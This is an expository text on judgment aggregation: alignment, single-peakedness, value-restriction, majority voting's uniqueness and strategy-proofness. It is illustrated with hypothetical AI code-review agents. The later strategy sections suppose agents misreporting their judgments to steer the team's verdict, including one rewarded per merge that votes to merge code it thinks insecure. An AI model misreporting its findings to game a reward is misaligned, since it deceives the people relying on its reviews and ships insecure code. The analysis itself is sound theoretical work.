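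On the code-review agenda, the distance is the number of agents in the smallest of the groups voting 111, 100 and 010, since leaving out that group restores alignment with the fewest removals. The distance is a poor guide to whether the verdict is consistent. The seven agents in the table are one ballot away from alignment, yet p gets five votes, q gets four and r gets three, which gives the inconsistent verdict 110. If 51 of 101 agents vote 111, 25 vote 100 and 25 vote 010, the distance is 25, but the verdict is the consistent 111, because more than half the agents vote that way. The distance is more useful for comparing how well different teams, or one team on different tasks, fit a single order.

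### Positions and thresholds on one dimension

List interprets alignment in terms of a left-right dimension, such as from most liberal to most conservative. Suppose each member has a position on this dimension and each proposition has an acceptance threshold on it, so that everyone on one side of the threshold accepts the proposition and everyone on the other side rejects it. The votes are then aligned. Members may disagree about every proposition, provided that they differ along only one dimension. Dietrich and List call this a "meta-agreement", in contrast to a substantive agreement about which judgments to hold.

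In the code review, the dimension might be strictness. Suppose the agents have the same evidence and differ only in how much proof they demand. Suppose also that the evidence that the change is secure is weaker than the evidence that it does what was asked. Lenient agents then vote 111, moderate ones vote 100 and the strictest vote 000. Nobody votes 010, because anyone satisfied that the change is secure is also satisfied that it does what was asked. The pattern fails if one agent is strict only about security, another is strict only about the request, and a third is lenient about both.

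Any aligned profile fits this description after the fact, because we can number the members along the structuring order and put each threshold where the answer changes. An order found this way is not evidence that the members really differ along one dimension, and a different order may be needed for the next vote. Predicting future votes requires a dimension identified beforehand and evidence that the members' answers follow it.

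List compares alignment to single-peakedness, a condition on voters' rankings of options that the economist Duncan Black introduced in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be ordered so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. By Black's theorem, the median voter's favourite is then the majority winner. Both conditions rely on a single dimension, and both are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding their respective paradoxes. However, List's condition orders the members rather than the options.

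Unidimensional alignment is closer to order restriction, a condition on preferences that Dietrich and List trace to Rothstein. Preferences are order-restricted if the voters can be ordered so that, for any two options x and y, all who prefer x to y are on one side of all who prefer y to x. Single-crossing preferences, which economists often assume, are a special case. Rewriting each ranking as judgments on propositions such as "x is preferable to y" makes order restriction the same condition as unidimensional alignment. Condorcet's three voters fail it for the same reason as the three code reviewers, because each voter is the only one to dissent on one pair of options.

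Neither single-peakedness nor alignment implies the other. Suppose three agents rank four possible fixes, a, b, c and d, ordered from the smallest change to the largest. The first agent's ranking is b > a > c > d, the second's is b > c > d > a, and the third's is c > b > a > d. All three rankings are single-peaked. But the first agent is alone in preferring a to c, the second is alone in preferring d to a, and the third is alone in preferring c to b, so the profile isn't aligned. The majority ranking is b > c > a > d, which is consistent but isn't any agent's ranking.

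A profile can be unidimensionally aligned without being single-peaked. Suppose three agents rank three fixes, from best to worst, as a, b, c, then a, c, b, then c, b, a. The second agent agrees with at least one other agent on every pair, so the profile is aligned and the second agent's ranking is the majority ranking. But each fix comes last in one of the rankings. This can't happen in a single-peaked profile, because the fix in the middle of the shared order never comes last.

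### Whether any other rule would work

List argued that when a team's votes are aligned, no other rule is as fair and consistent as majority voting. His theorem states that, on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule whose verdicts are consistent, complete apart from ties, and closed under implication.

The proof is short for a team with an odd number n of agents voting on the code-review agenda. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the team accepts a proposition depends only on how many votes it gets. Call a number winning if the team accepts a proposition with exactly that many votes. If k agents accept a proposition, n − k accept its negation, and the team must accept exactly one of the two, so exactly one of k and n − k is winning. Now suppose that k is winning and some larger number l is not. Let k agents vote 111, l − k vote 010 and the rest vote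 000, which is an aligned profile. The team then accepts r, which has k votes, and rejects q, which has l, although r implies q. This contradiction shows that any number larger than a winning one is also winning. The winning numbers must therefore be those above n/2.

The original uniqueness theorem covered too many agendas, because it assumed only that the agenda contains two separate propositions and their conjunction, along with all negations. *Corrigendum to "A possibility theorem on aggregation over multiple interconnected propositions"* (List 2006) corrects this by adding an assumption about the agenda. The correction affects only uniqueness, so the theorem about the median member and the guarantee that aligned votes produce a consistent verdict still hold as first stated.

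This example shows why the original assumption isn't enough. Suppose the code review has a fourth proposition, s, "the change meets both conditions or neither". The consistent judgment sets, in the order p, q, r, s, are then 1111, 1000, 0100 and 0001. In any three of these, each has a value for some proposition that neither of the others has, so an aligned profile can contain at most two of them. The proof fails because it needs one with three.

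On this larger agenda, a team with an odd number of agents could accept a proposition whenever an odd number of them accept it. An aligned team has at most two camps, exactly one of which has an odd number of members, so the rule always adopts that camp's consistent judgment set. If four agents vote 1111 and one votes 1000, the team adopts 1000. This rule would be absurd for code review, but it satisfies all the conditions of the original theorem.

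List also considers rules that adopt the judgments of someone other than the median member, such as the second from the left. In his table, this is Member 2, who accepts Q and rejects P. Each of these propositions has two supporters, so accepting one and rejecting the other violates systematicity. The team would also have to decide which end of the row is the left, because reversing a structuring order produces another structuring order.

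With the corrected assumption, uniqueness extends to any larger collection of profiles that includes all the aligned ones. If an anonymous and systematic rule works on such a collection, it must be majority voting, so relaxing the condition on the votes can't allow a different rule of this kind. If the collection includes every possible profile, the failing profile rules out majority voting for a team with an odd number of code reviewers. No anonymous and systematic rule then works, as the impossibility theorem states.

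Dietrich and List prove a second uniqueness theorem, which builds on May's classic result singling out majority voting for one yes-or-no question. They replace systematicity with acceptance/rejection neutrality, which requires that if the members who accept a proposition in one profile are exactly those who don't accept it in another, the group accepts it in exactly one of the two profiles. They show that a consistent, anonymous and neutral rule must be majority voting if the profiles it covers are "minimally rich" and no proposition on the agenda is true or false by logic alone. They need no other assumption about the agenda and, unlike May, don't have to assume that extra support never hurts a proposition.

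Minimal richness is more demanding than it sounds. For each proposition p, the domain must include every profile in which some members accept only p, some accept only not-p, and any others accept nothing. The proof depends on members who accept nothing. Suppose p could win with k votes, where k is at most half of the team's n members. By neutrality, not-p must win with either k or n − k votes. Some profile then gives both p and not-p a winning number of votes, with any remaining members accepting nothing, and the team would accept a contradiction. So no number up to half can win and, by neutrality, every number above half does. The theorem is in effect limited to odd teams, because majority voting itself violates this form of neutrality when an even team is tied.

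A team whose agents must answer every question never produces such profiles, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The odd-number rule is again a counterexample. If a team with an odd number of agents votes only on p and q and every ballot is complete, the rule is consistent, anonymous and neutral, but it isn't majority voting. If agents may leave questions blank, the rule can be inconsistent, since one vote for p, one vote for not-p and one blank ballot would make the team accept both p and not-p.

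## Weaker conditions on the votes that still suffice

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, call alignment "a very demanding condition". They treat the different readings of a vague word as voters. Readings that differ only in where they draw the line between bald and not bald may well be aligned, but List, Egré and Dietrich see no reason to expect this when several vague words are involved. Much the same applies to reviewers who set their own standards for "secure" and for "does what was asked".

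Dietrich and List identified several weaker conditions that still guarantee a consistent majority verdict. Some help only when agents may leave questions blank, as a specialist reviewer might.

### Conditions for ballots with blanks

An agent who leaves p blank accepts neither p nor not-p. For alignment, such an agent counts as a non-supporter of both.

A profile is single-plateaued if the propositions, not the members, can be ordered so that every judgment set is an unbroken interval. Three of the code-review ballots fit such an order.

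| Ballot | q | r | p | not-q | not-r | not-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | | | |
| 100 | | | yes | yes | yes | |
| 000 | | | | yes | yes | yes |

Dietrich and List imagine members and propositions placed on a scale, such as one from pessimism to optimism about the climate, with each member accepting every proposition close enough to their own position. The majority verdict is then consistent. Any two majorities overlap, so some member accepts both the first and the last of the majority-accepted propositions on the scale. That member also accepts every proposition between them, so their consistent judgment set contains the team's whole verdict.

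In the reverse pattern, single-canyonedness, the propositions that a member does not accept form an unbroken interval, so the accepted ones sit at one or both ends of the order. Suppose four agents vote on p, on q, and on whether the change has tests and documentation.

| | p | has tests | the four negations | has documentation | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
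| Agent 2 | yes | yes | | | |
| Agent 3 | | | | yes | yes |
| Agent 4 | yes | | | | yes |

Every single-canyoned profile is also single-plateaued. A consistent member accepts at most half the agenda, so neither block of accepted propositions at the ends of the order extends past the middle. If we cut the order in the middle and swap the halves, the two blocks join into one plateau.

Unidimensional orderedness again involves arranging the members in a row. The supporters of each proposition must stand next to one another, but they can be anywhere in the row.

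| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes | blank |
| q | blank | yes | yes |
| r | blank | yes | blank |

Alignment rules out this row because the only supporter of r stands between two non-supporters. Dietrich and List suggest that a proposal to raise emissions taxes moderately might likewise attract support only from the centre.

A group of neighbours that makes up more than half the row must include the middle member, so the middle member accepts everything the team accepts, but the team may accept less. Here it accepts p and q by two votes out of three, but r gets one vote and not-r gets none. The team's verdict is consistent, but the team takes no position on a merge that the policy requires. Under alignment the team adopts the middle member's whole judgment set, including r. A team that relies on orderedness should therefore add whatever its verdict implies,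 which can't create a contradiction because the verdict is already consistent.

When members may abstain, alignment implies all three of these conditions, and single-canyonedness implies single-plateauedness. No other implications hold among the four. For example, the four agents in the canyon table are not unidimensionally ordered. Only Agents 1 and 2 accept that the change has tests, and only Agents 1 and 3 accept that it has documentation, so Agent 1 must stand between Agents 2 and 3. Agent 4 would then have to stand next to Agent 2 because of p and next to Agent 3 because of q, which is impossible.

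Orderedness doesn't imply single-plateauedness either. If three specialists all accept p and each also accepts one finding of their own, about security, tests or documentation, the profile is ordered however the specialists are lined up. But it isn't single-plateaued, because p would need three immediate neighbours in an order of the propositions and can have only two. And if one agent accepts only p, another only q and a third only not-r, the profile is single-plateaued but not single-canyoned, because each of these three propositions would have to be at an end of the order, which has only two ends.

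These differences disappear if every ballot is complete. Each judgment set then contains exactly half the agenda, so all the plateaus have the same length. If we order the members by where their plateaus begin, the plateaus move in only one direction across the propositions, so the members who accept a given proposition are next to each other. The same is true of those who accept its negation. Since every member belongs to exactly one of these two groups, each group must occupy one end of the order, which is alignment.

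A team whose agents must answer every question therefore learns nothing from these three conditions that the alignment test doesn't already reveal.

### Different orders for different topics

A team can also be orderly on each topic without being orderly overall. Suppose a code change is secure exactly when it checks its inputs and hides its passwords, and its style is acceptable exactly when its names are clear and its layout is standard. Suppose also that the team should merge the change exactly when it is secure and its style is acceptable.

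| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks inputs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hides passwords | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear names | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Standard layout | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From most lenient to strictest, the agents line up as 1, 2, 3 on security and 2, 1, 3 on style. No single ordering works for every proposition, because each agent is the lone dissenter somewhere: Agent 1 on passwords, Agent 2 on layout and Agent 3 on inputs. The majority verdict is still consistent. It matches Agent 2's answers on security and Agent 1's on style, so some agent can defend each part, although no agent holds the whole verdict.

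Dietrich and List call such conditions local. A profile is locally aligned if it is aligned on each smaller agenda in a chosen family, possibly with a different row for each agenda. The other three conditions also have local versions.

Not every family guarantees consistency. Checking alignment only within the security questions and within the style questions is not enough, because the team could still accept "secure" and "acceptable style" but reject the merge. (The agents do line up on those three propositions, in the order 1, 3, 2.) Choosing groups by size can also fail. In the original code review, the profile of 111, 100 and 010 is aligned on each pair of questions, yet the majority verdict on all three is inconsistent.

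It is enough to check minimal inconsistent sets, because every inconsistent verdict contains at least one. If the profile is aligned on each such set together with its negations, the majority fails to accept at least one proposition in each set. In the original code review, this condition is no weaker than alignment on the whole agenda, because {p, q, not-r} and its negations make up the whole agenda.

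Checking every minimal inconsistent set can be stricter than necessary. One such set in the larger review consists of "checks inputs", "hides passwords", "acceptable style" and "don't merge". The agents aren't aligned on it, since each is the only one to reject one of the first three. But if the team accepted all four propositions, it would also have to accept or reject "secure". Accepting it would contradict "acceptable style" and "don't merge", and rejecting it would contradict "checks inputs" and "hides passwords". Either way, three of the team's judgments would contradict each other, so a check on those smaller sets would have ruled this out.

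Dietrich and List generalise this using irreducible sets. An inconsistent set is reducible if there is a smaller inconsistent set in which every new proposition follows from some part of the original that omits at least two of its members. Otherwise it is irreducible. Here "secure" follows from the findings on inputs and passwords, which leaves two propositions unused. Dietrich and List prove that any complete inconsistent verdict contains an irreducible set, so when all the ballots are complete, it is enough to check the irreducible sets.

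This shortcut can fail when agents leave propositions blank. Suppose three agents all vote against merging and leave "secure" blank. Agent 1 accepts the findings on inputs and passwords, Agent 2 accepts those on inputs and style, and Agent 3 accepts those on passwords and style. They leave everything else blank. For every irreducible set, the agents can be lined up so that the supporters of each proposition are next to each other. Yet a majority accepts inputs, passwords, style and not merging, which is a contradiction. The majority accepts no smaller contradiction, because the team took no side on "secure".

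### Value-restriction and Sen's condition

Value-restriction involves no orders. It requires every minimal inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. This suffices because any two majorities overlap, as in the proof for the median property. If the majority verdict were inconsistent, both propositions in some such pair would have majority support, so some member would have accepted both, which the condition rules out.

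All the conditions based on a single order imply value-restriction, and so do their local versions on minimal inconsistent sets. With plateaus, for instance, anyone who accepts the first and last propositions of an inconsistent set must also accept the rest of it. Dietrich and List call the condition weak value-restriction when it is required only of the irreducible sets, and this weaker condition suffices when the ballots are complete.

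In the code review, the set to check is {p, q, not-r}. With complete ballots, each pair in it belongs to exactly one ballot:

| Pair | Only ballot that accepts both |
|---|---|
| p and q | 111 |
| p and not-r | 100 |
| q and not-r | 010 |

Value-restriction fails exactly when the ballots 111, 100 and 010 all occur, because only then is every pair used. Alignment fails for the same profiles, so value-restriction, though looser, accepts no additional profiles for this agenda.

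When agents rank options, value-restriction allows some profiles that alignment in a row rules out. Suppose four agents rank two small patches, a and c, and a full rewrite, b, as b > a > c, b > c > a, a > c > b and c > a > b. No row aligns these agents, because whether b beats a and whether a beats c each split them two to two, but into different pairs, and a row of four can be divided evenly only in the middle. The profile is still value-restricted. A cycle in one direction would need someone to accept both a > b and b > c, and a cycle in the other direction would need someone to accept both c > b and b > a. Only an agent who ranks the rewrite in the middle could accept either pair, and all four rank it first or last.

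This is a case of triplewise value-restriction, a condition that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1966. It requires that any three options include one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks third. Dietrich and List prove that, for complete rankings, Sen's condition, value-restriction and weak value-restriction are equivalent.

In *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, Elsholtz and List (2005) restate Sen's condition in a way that shows its resemblance to the code review. They divide the six rankings of three options into two groups. One group contains a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and the other contains their reversals. Sen's condition holds exactly when each group includes at least one ranking that no voter holds. Each group works like the ballots 111, 100 and 010, since any two of its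 rankings share one claim about which option is better and all three together can produce the paradox.

### When the numbers matter

The conditions so far, including alignment, are structural because they depend only on which judgment sets occur in a profile. Majority-consistency is a numerical condition, since it also depends on how many people hold each judgment set. A profile is majority-consistent if every minimal inconsistent set of propositions contains at least one that does not win a majority. This is necessary and sufficient for the majority verdict to be consistent.

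Two teams of eleven code reviewers show the difference.

| | 111 | 100 | 010 | 000 | Votes for p | Votes for q | Votes for r | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 111 |
| Team B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 110 |

Both teams violate value-restriction, and the same four ballots occur in each, so no structural condition can distinguish them. Yet only Team B's majority verdict is inconsistent. If one agent votes 100, one votes 010 and the other nine divide between 111 and 000, the verdict is inconsistent only when five vote 111 and four vote 000, as in Team B. With six or more votes for 111 the team merges, and with four or fewer it rejects both p and q.

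Team A's majority verdict can become inconsistent if some agents drop out. Suppose four of the seven agents who voted 111 time out before the team counts the votes. The remaining seven agents split 3, 1, 1, 2. Now p and q each have four votes and r has three, so the verdict is 110, which is inconsistent. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call a condition hereditary if it survives the removal of any voters or options. They give a similar example in which four voters have an option that no other beats, but removing one voter leaves Condorcet's cycle. Value-restriction survives the loss of members, because removing a ballot can't make anyone accept a pair that nobody accepted before.

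In the code review, any sufficient condition looser than value-restriction has to depend on how many agents cast each ballot, not only on which ballots occur. This is because whenever 111, 100 and 010 all occur, some numbers of agents casting them produce a contradiction. One agent for each is enough if nobody votes 000, and two for each are enough if one agent votes 000.

For rankings, Elsholtz and List give an exact condition for cycles, adapted from a result by Miller. It considers every set of three options and cancels each ranking against its reverse. With an odd number of voters, there is a majority cycle exactly when all three rankings from one of the two groups are left over and each makes up less than half of what remains. Elsholtz and List suggest that the gap between Sen's condition and this one may be too narrow for an appealing generalisation. The exact condition is harder than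 Sen's to explain as a kind of agreement among the voters.

Majority-consistency also has little predictive value. Testing it means counting the votes and checking the verdict for contradictions, which a team should do anyway. A structural condition is more useful when the team has some reason to expect that a certain ballot, or a certain pair of judgments, will never occur.

### Which condition to test first

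A team that cares only about consistency can check value-restriction first, because a profile that fails it also fails every stricter structural condition. If the team also wants one member who can defend the whole verdict, it is worth checking alignment first.

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) proposes a test for alignment that can pass judgment sets that are not aligned. The test looks for a row in which each judgment set lies between its two immediate neighbours, that is, agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. The row 111, 100, 000, 010 passes, but it is not aligned, because the answers on q run yes, no, no, yes. If two agents vote 111, two vote 100, two vote 010 and one votes 000, the group passes the test, yet the majority verdict is 110, which is inconsistent. To guarantee alignment, each judgment set must lie between every pair of sets on opposite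 sides of it, not only its immediate neighbours.

The full sequence runs from the strictest condition to the loosest, and a team can stop at the first one that holds.

| Step | Condition to test | What failure shows | What failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unidimensional alignment | No single row of members fits every proposition | That the verdict is inconsistent |
| 2 (only if ballots have blanks) | Single-plateauedness and unidimensional orderedness | Neither one order of the propositions nor one row of members fits the votes | That the votes are disorderly on each topic taken alone |
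| 3 | The local versions, on each minimal inconsistent set, or only on irreducible sets if all ballots are complete | On at least one group of connected propositions, the votes fit no single order | That these ballots could ever produce a contradiction |
| 4 | Value-restriction, or weak value-restriction if all ballots are complete | In some inconsistent set, every pair of propositions has a member who accepts both; in the code review, some numbers of the same ballots would give a contradiction | That the actual numbers give one |
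| 5 | Majority-consistency | The verdict is inconsistent | Which members are mistaken, or that the same ballots in other numbers would also clash |

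## When members have no reason to misreport

So far the agents have voted for what they judge to be true. Under the premise-based procedure, in which the team votes only on p and q and derives r, an agent can sometimes get a result it prefers by voting against its own judgment. On the failing profile of 111, 100 and 010, honest votes on p and q lead the team to merge, although Agents 2 and 3 both judge that it should not. If Agent 3 votes against q as well as p, q loses two to one and the team rejects the change.

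Whether Agent 3 would do this depends on what it cares about. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, therefore separate opportunities to misreport from incentives to do so. A rule is manipulable if, on some profile, an agent who disagrees with the team's verdict on a proposition can change that verdict to match its own judgment by submitting a false ballot. Otherwise the rule is non-manipulable, whatever the agents' preferences. A rule is strategy-proof, under a given assumption about preferences, if no agent ever prefers the result of a false ballot to the result of an honest one.

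Agent 3 can get r rejected, but only by making the team reject q, which Agent 3 believes. An outcome-oriented agent will do this because it cares only about the verdict on r. A reason-oriented agent cares only about the verdicts on p and q, so it will not. Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented agents.

If all the agents are outcome-oriented, voting on p and q and deriving r has no advantage over voting on r alone. Dietrich and List prove that the two procedures give such agents the same decision on every profile. An outcome-oriented agent can never do better than to vote for both premises if it judges r true, and against both if it judges r false. On the failing profile, the ballots on p and q become 11, 00 and 00, so the team rejects the change, as it would by voting on r alone. The premise-based team would also tell the developer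 that the change fails both conditions, even though, for each condition, a majority privately thinks the change meets it. The premise-based procedure is therefore a good choice only if the agents care about getting the findings on p and q right.

### Why honest voting is best under majority voting

Majority voting on each proposition gives members no opportunity to manipulate because it is independent and monotonic. Independence, which is part of systematicity, means that the team's verdict on a proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition. Monotonicity means that an extra vote for a proposition never turns acceptance into rejection. Dietrich and List prove that, if every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets can occur, a rule is non-manipulable exactly when it has both properties.

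These properties are enough because an agent can't correct any verdict it thinks is wrong by misreporting. Suppose an agent rejects q but the team accepts it. If the agent's false ballot also rejects q, the votes on q stay the same and so, by independence, does the verdict. If the false ballot accepts q, it adds a vote for q, and by monotonicity the team still accepts q. This half of the proof works even if only some profiles can occur.

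The other half needs the full range of profiles. If a rule isn't monotonic, some agent can get a proposition rejected by voting for it. If a rule isn't independent, two profiles have the same votes on some proposition q but different verdicts on it. If we turn the first profile into the second by changing one ballot at a time, the verdict on q flips at some step, even though the agent whose ballot changed votes the same way on q in both ballots. Only one of the two verdicts matches that vote. If the agent's honest ballot leads to the wrong verdict, the agent can gain by submitting the other ballot.

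Whether an agent with an opportunity to manipulate the outcome also has an incentive to do so depends on its preferences, which Dietrich and List assume respect closeness. One verdict is at least as close to an agent's judgments as another if it matches them on every proposition where the other does, and the agent then likes it at least as much. For an agent that judges 111, the verdict 110 is closer than 100, because both match the agent on p but only 110 matches it on q. The verdicts 100 and 010 each match the agent on a different proposition, so neither is closer and the agent may rank them either way. Preferring verdicts with a smaller Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which a verdict differs from the agent's judgments, is one way of respecting closeness.

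Under majority voting, an agent who misreports its judgments can change the outcome only on the propositions it misreports, and only from a verdict it agrees with to one it rejects. The outcome under honest voting therefore matches the agent's real judgments wherever the outcome under misreporting does, so it is at least as close to those judgments and the agent likes it at least as much.

Suppose three agents judge 111, 100 and 000. If all three vote honestly, the majority verdict is 100. The third agent, which rejects p, would like to change it. If the other two vote honestly, the third agent's four possible ballots have these results.

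| Third agent's ballot | Team's verdict | Where the verdict matches its judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 000 (honest) | 100 | q and r |
| 100 | 100 | q and r |
| 010 | 110 | r |
| 111 | 111 | nowhere |

The result also covers outcome-oriented and reason-oriented agents, because their preferences respect closeness on part of the agenda.

Dietrich and List allow every closeness-respecting preference, not only those based on Hamming distance, and the difference matters. Botan, Novaro and Endriss (2016), in *Group Manipulation in Judgment Aggregation*, describe a rule for two unconnected propositions, p and q, that accepts both if Agent 1 accepts p and otherwise rejects both. The rule isn't independent, yet Agent 1 can't reduce the number of verdicts it disagrees with by lying. If it accepts p and rejects q, for example, it gets one of the two verdicts it wants however it votes. But if it cares more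 about q than about p, it gains by voting against p.

Closeness-respecting preferences are less plausible when the verdict can be inconsistent, so the case for honest voting is much stronger when the team can rule out contradictions. On the failing profile, Agent 1 could replace its honest 111 with 100, which would change the verdict from 110 to the consistent 100. If Agent 1's preferences respect closeness, it must like 110 at least as much as 100, because 110 also matches its judgment on q. But an agent that wants a verdict the developer can use would prefer 100 and so have a reason to lie.

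### When every profile can occur

Dietrich and List also prove an impossibility theorem. It applies to path-connected agendas, on which a chain of conditional entailments leads from any proposition to any other, leaving aside propositions that are true or false by logic alone. One proposition conditionally entails another if the second follows from the first together with other propositions on the agenda, but not from those other propositions alone. On such an agenda, only a dictatorship meets all of these conditions:

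1. The rule gives a verdict for every profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
2. The verdict is always complete and consistent.
3. Each proposition wins on some profile and loses on another.
4. The rule is non-manipulable.

The theorem resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. Under that theorem, if a voting rule always picks a single winner from any set of rankings and three or more candidates can win, the rule is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship.

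In Dietrich and List's main example, a committee deciding on tenure also votes on the rule that connects its conclusion to its premises. If the code-review team voted on its merge policy too, the agenda would be path-connected. For example, not-p entails r given q and the denial of the policy, because if p is false, the policy can be false only if r is true. And r entails p given the policy, so a chain of entailments leads from not-p to p.

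With the policy fixed, not-p leads to not-r, and not-r leads to not-q if p is true, but no chain leads from a negative finding to a positive one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the code review. The team can avoid both manipulation and dictatorship by using the rule described earlier, which accepts p, q or r only when the vote for it is unanimous.

A team that finds this too strict can give up completeness, since voting on r alone and supermajority rules are non-manipulable but leave questions open. Or it can rely on a restricted domain, such as aligned profiles. On these profiles, majority voting is consistent, independent and monotonic, so it meets the theorem's other conditions without a dictator.

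### Agents that want a verdict they think is false

All these results assume that members want the group's verdict to match their own judgments. As Dietrich and List point out, accepting a proposition differs from wanting the group to accept it. They imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon emissions cause global warming but doesn't want the group to conclude this, since that would lead to higher taxes on emissions.

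An agent that earns a reward for every merged change is in a similar position. Suppose the three agents again judge 111, 100 and 000, and the second agent wants the change merged even though it thinks the code is insecure. It votes 111, and the team merges by two votes to one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because honest voting would have produced 100, which matches the second agent's judgments on every proposition. By Dietrich and List's definition, the agent therefore had no opportunity to manipulate the vote. Changing the agenda wouldn't help either, because the agent could misreport its judgment in the same way in a vote on r alone.

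Even an agent that likes its own judgment set best may have a reason to lie. Suppose the first agent, which judges 111, would rather have the team reject the change on every count than only on security, perhaps because a human reviews every complete failure. Voting 000 changes the verdict from 100 to 000. The agent's favourite verdict is still 111, but its preference for 000 over 100 doesn't respect closeness.

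Dietrich and List treat the assumption as empirical. They expect it to hold for people who want the group to reach the truth and believe their own judgments are true. They say it may also hold when all members want the same results from the group's actions and each is convinced that acting on its own beliefs would produce those results. A team of agents with a common objective might fit that description, but not if the designers score each agent on the number of changes the team merges.

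### Ballots that break the pattern

Another difficulty with relying on patterned votes is that alignment is a property of the whole profile, so whether a ballot fits can depend on the others. If the first two agents vote 111 and 100, a third ballot of 010 produces the contradiction, but 000 does not. If the first two agents both vote 100, a third ballot of 010 produces no contradiction.

In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List explain this with product domains. Each member has a fixed list of permitted judgment sets, and the domain contains every combination of choices from those lists. The aligned profiles of the code review do not form a product domain. Every unanimous profile is aligned, so each agent's list would have to include 111, 100 and 010. The failing profile is a combination of choices from these lists, but it isn't aligned.

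If the rule covers only aligned profiles, the vote is not a well-defined game, because a player's available moves in a game of simultaneous choices can't depend on what the other players choose. The usual idea of an honest strategy that is best whatever the others do then has no clear meaning. The restriction is also a problem in practice, because a voting procedure has to give each voter a list of valid choices and can't declare a ballot invalid because of how someone else voted.

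One response is to change the definition of strategy-proofness. Dietrich and List credit this to Saporiti and Tohmé, who studied voting with single-crossing preferences, the special case of order restriction mentioned earlier. "Conditional" strategy-proofness compares an honest ballot only with false ballots that keep the profile inside the domain, and requires the honest ballot to be at least as good. Majority voting on aligned profiles meets this requirement, but the comparison excludes the false ballot 010 that turns 111, 100 and 000 into the failing profile.

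That omission gives agents with closeness-respecting preferences no reason to lie, because majority voting is independent and monotonic on all profiles, aligned or not. In the example, voting 010 gave the third agent a worse result than voting honestly. But an agent that votes 010 by mistake, or for some other motive, still leaves the team with the inconsistent verdict 110. If the team then uses a repair rule to choose a consistent verdict, the result on one proposition may depend on the votes on another, and an agent may benefit from lying.

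### Fixing the permitted ballots in advance

The team can instead turn the safe pattern into a product domain by allowing only the ballots 111, 100 and 000 and refusing 010. Every combination of these ballots is aligned, so the majority verdict is always consistent. Honest voting is also best for every agent that holds one of the three permitted views and has closeness-respecting preferences. Dietrich and List note that the judgment sets in any aligned profile form such a list.

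The restriction harms an honest agent that believes 010, meaning that the change is secure but doesn't do what was asked. Suppose the three agents judge 111, 010 and 000. Without the restriction, their honest votes would give the consistent verdict 010. With it, the second agent must choose strategically between ballots it doesn't believe, even though it only wants to report its view. If it votes 000, the team records the code as insecure, although two of its three members think it is secure. If it votes 111, the team merges a change that two members think does the wrong thing. The first result matches the agent's view on p and r and the second matches it on q, so closeness to that view doesn't settle which result the agent should prefer.

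Allowing blanks makes this less harmful. The second agent can reject p and r and leave q blank. No permitted ballot then accepts q while rejecting r, so value-restriction holds and the verdict is still consistent. In the example, q gets one vote for and one against, so the team takes no position on security instead of recording a finding that most of its members reject.

If all the agents have the same list, an odd team of three or more has to exclude at least one of 111, 100 and 010, because together these can produce the contradiction. Excluding 111 would mean never merging anything, so the team should exclude either 100 or 010, whichever it less expects an honest agent to hold. In the earlier case of agents that differ only in strictness, no honest agent votes 010, so excluding it blocks only mistaken or dishonest ballots.

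Dietrich and List make a general claim about such lists but leave the proof to later work. It concerns product domains in which all members have the same list and majority verdicts are always consistent and complete. If no larger domain of this kind gives the same guarantee, they claim, then the permitted ballots, taken together, must satisfy value-restriction. They conclude that value-restriction is, in this sense, the most general condition available.

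The claim depends on all agents having the same list of permitted ballots. In a team of three, one agent can safely keep all four ballots if the other two may vote only 111 or 000, because 100 and 010 can then never occur together. Yet for each pair from {p, q, not-r}, some permitted ballot accepts both members.

### Honest voting on agendas with the median property

If a team's agenda has the median property, every profile is safe, so the team doesn't need to refuse any consistent ballot. Nehring and Puppe show how this affects incentives, starting with preferences over consistent verdicts. An agent's preferences are generalised single-peaked if it has a favourite verdict and prefers y to z whenever y lies between the favourite and z. As before, y lies between two verdicts if it agrees with both wherever they agree. This assumption is close to Dietrich and List's, but it avoids the awkward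 comparisons with inconsistent verdicts.

Nehring and Puppe consider rules that can produce every consistent verdict, for agents with a sufficiently wide range of generalised single-peaked preferences. They show that such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it uses only each agent's favourite verdict and combines these favourites in an independent and monotonic way that respects unanimity. A team that wants such a rule therefore needs only one judgment set from each agent, not a full ranking of verdicts. With an odd number of agents and an agenda that has the median property, majority voting meets these conditions. Conversely, their results imply that the agenda must have the median property if a strategy-proof rule of this kind treats all propositions and their negations alike and isn't a dictatorship.

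The nested grades are a simple case. In the earlier example, five agents judged a defect harmless, minor, serious, critical and critical, and the verdict was "serious". The agent that judged it minor thinks this is too severe, but if it votes "harmless" instead, the middle grade is still "serious". If the team averaged scores from 0 to 3, that vote would lower the mean from 1.8 to 1.6, so the agent would have a reason to exaggerate.

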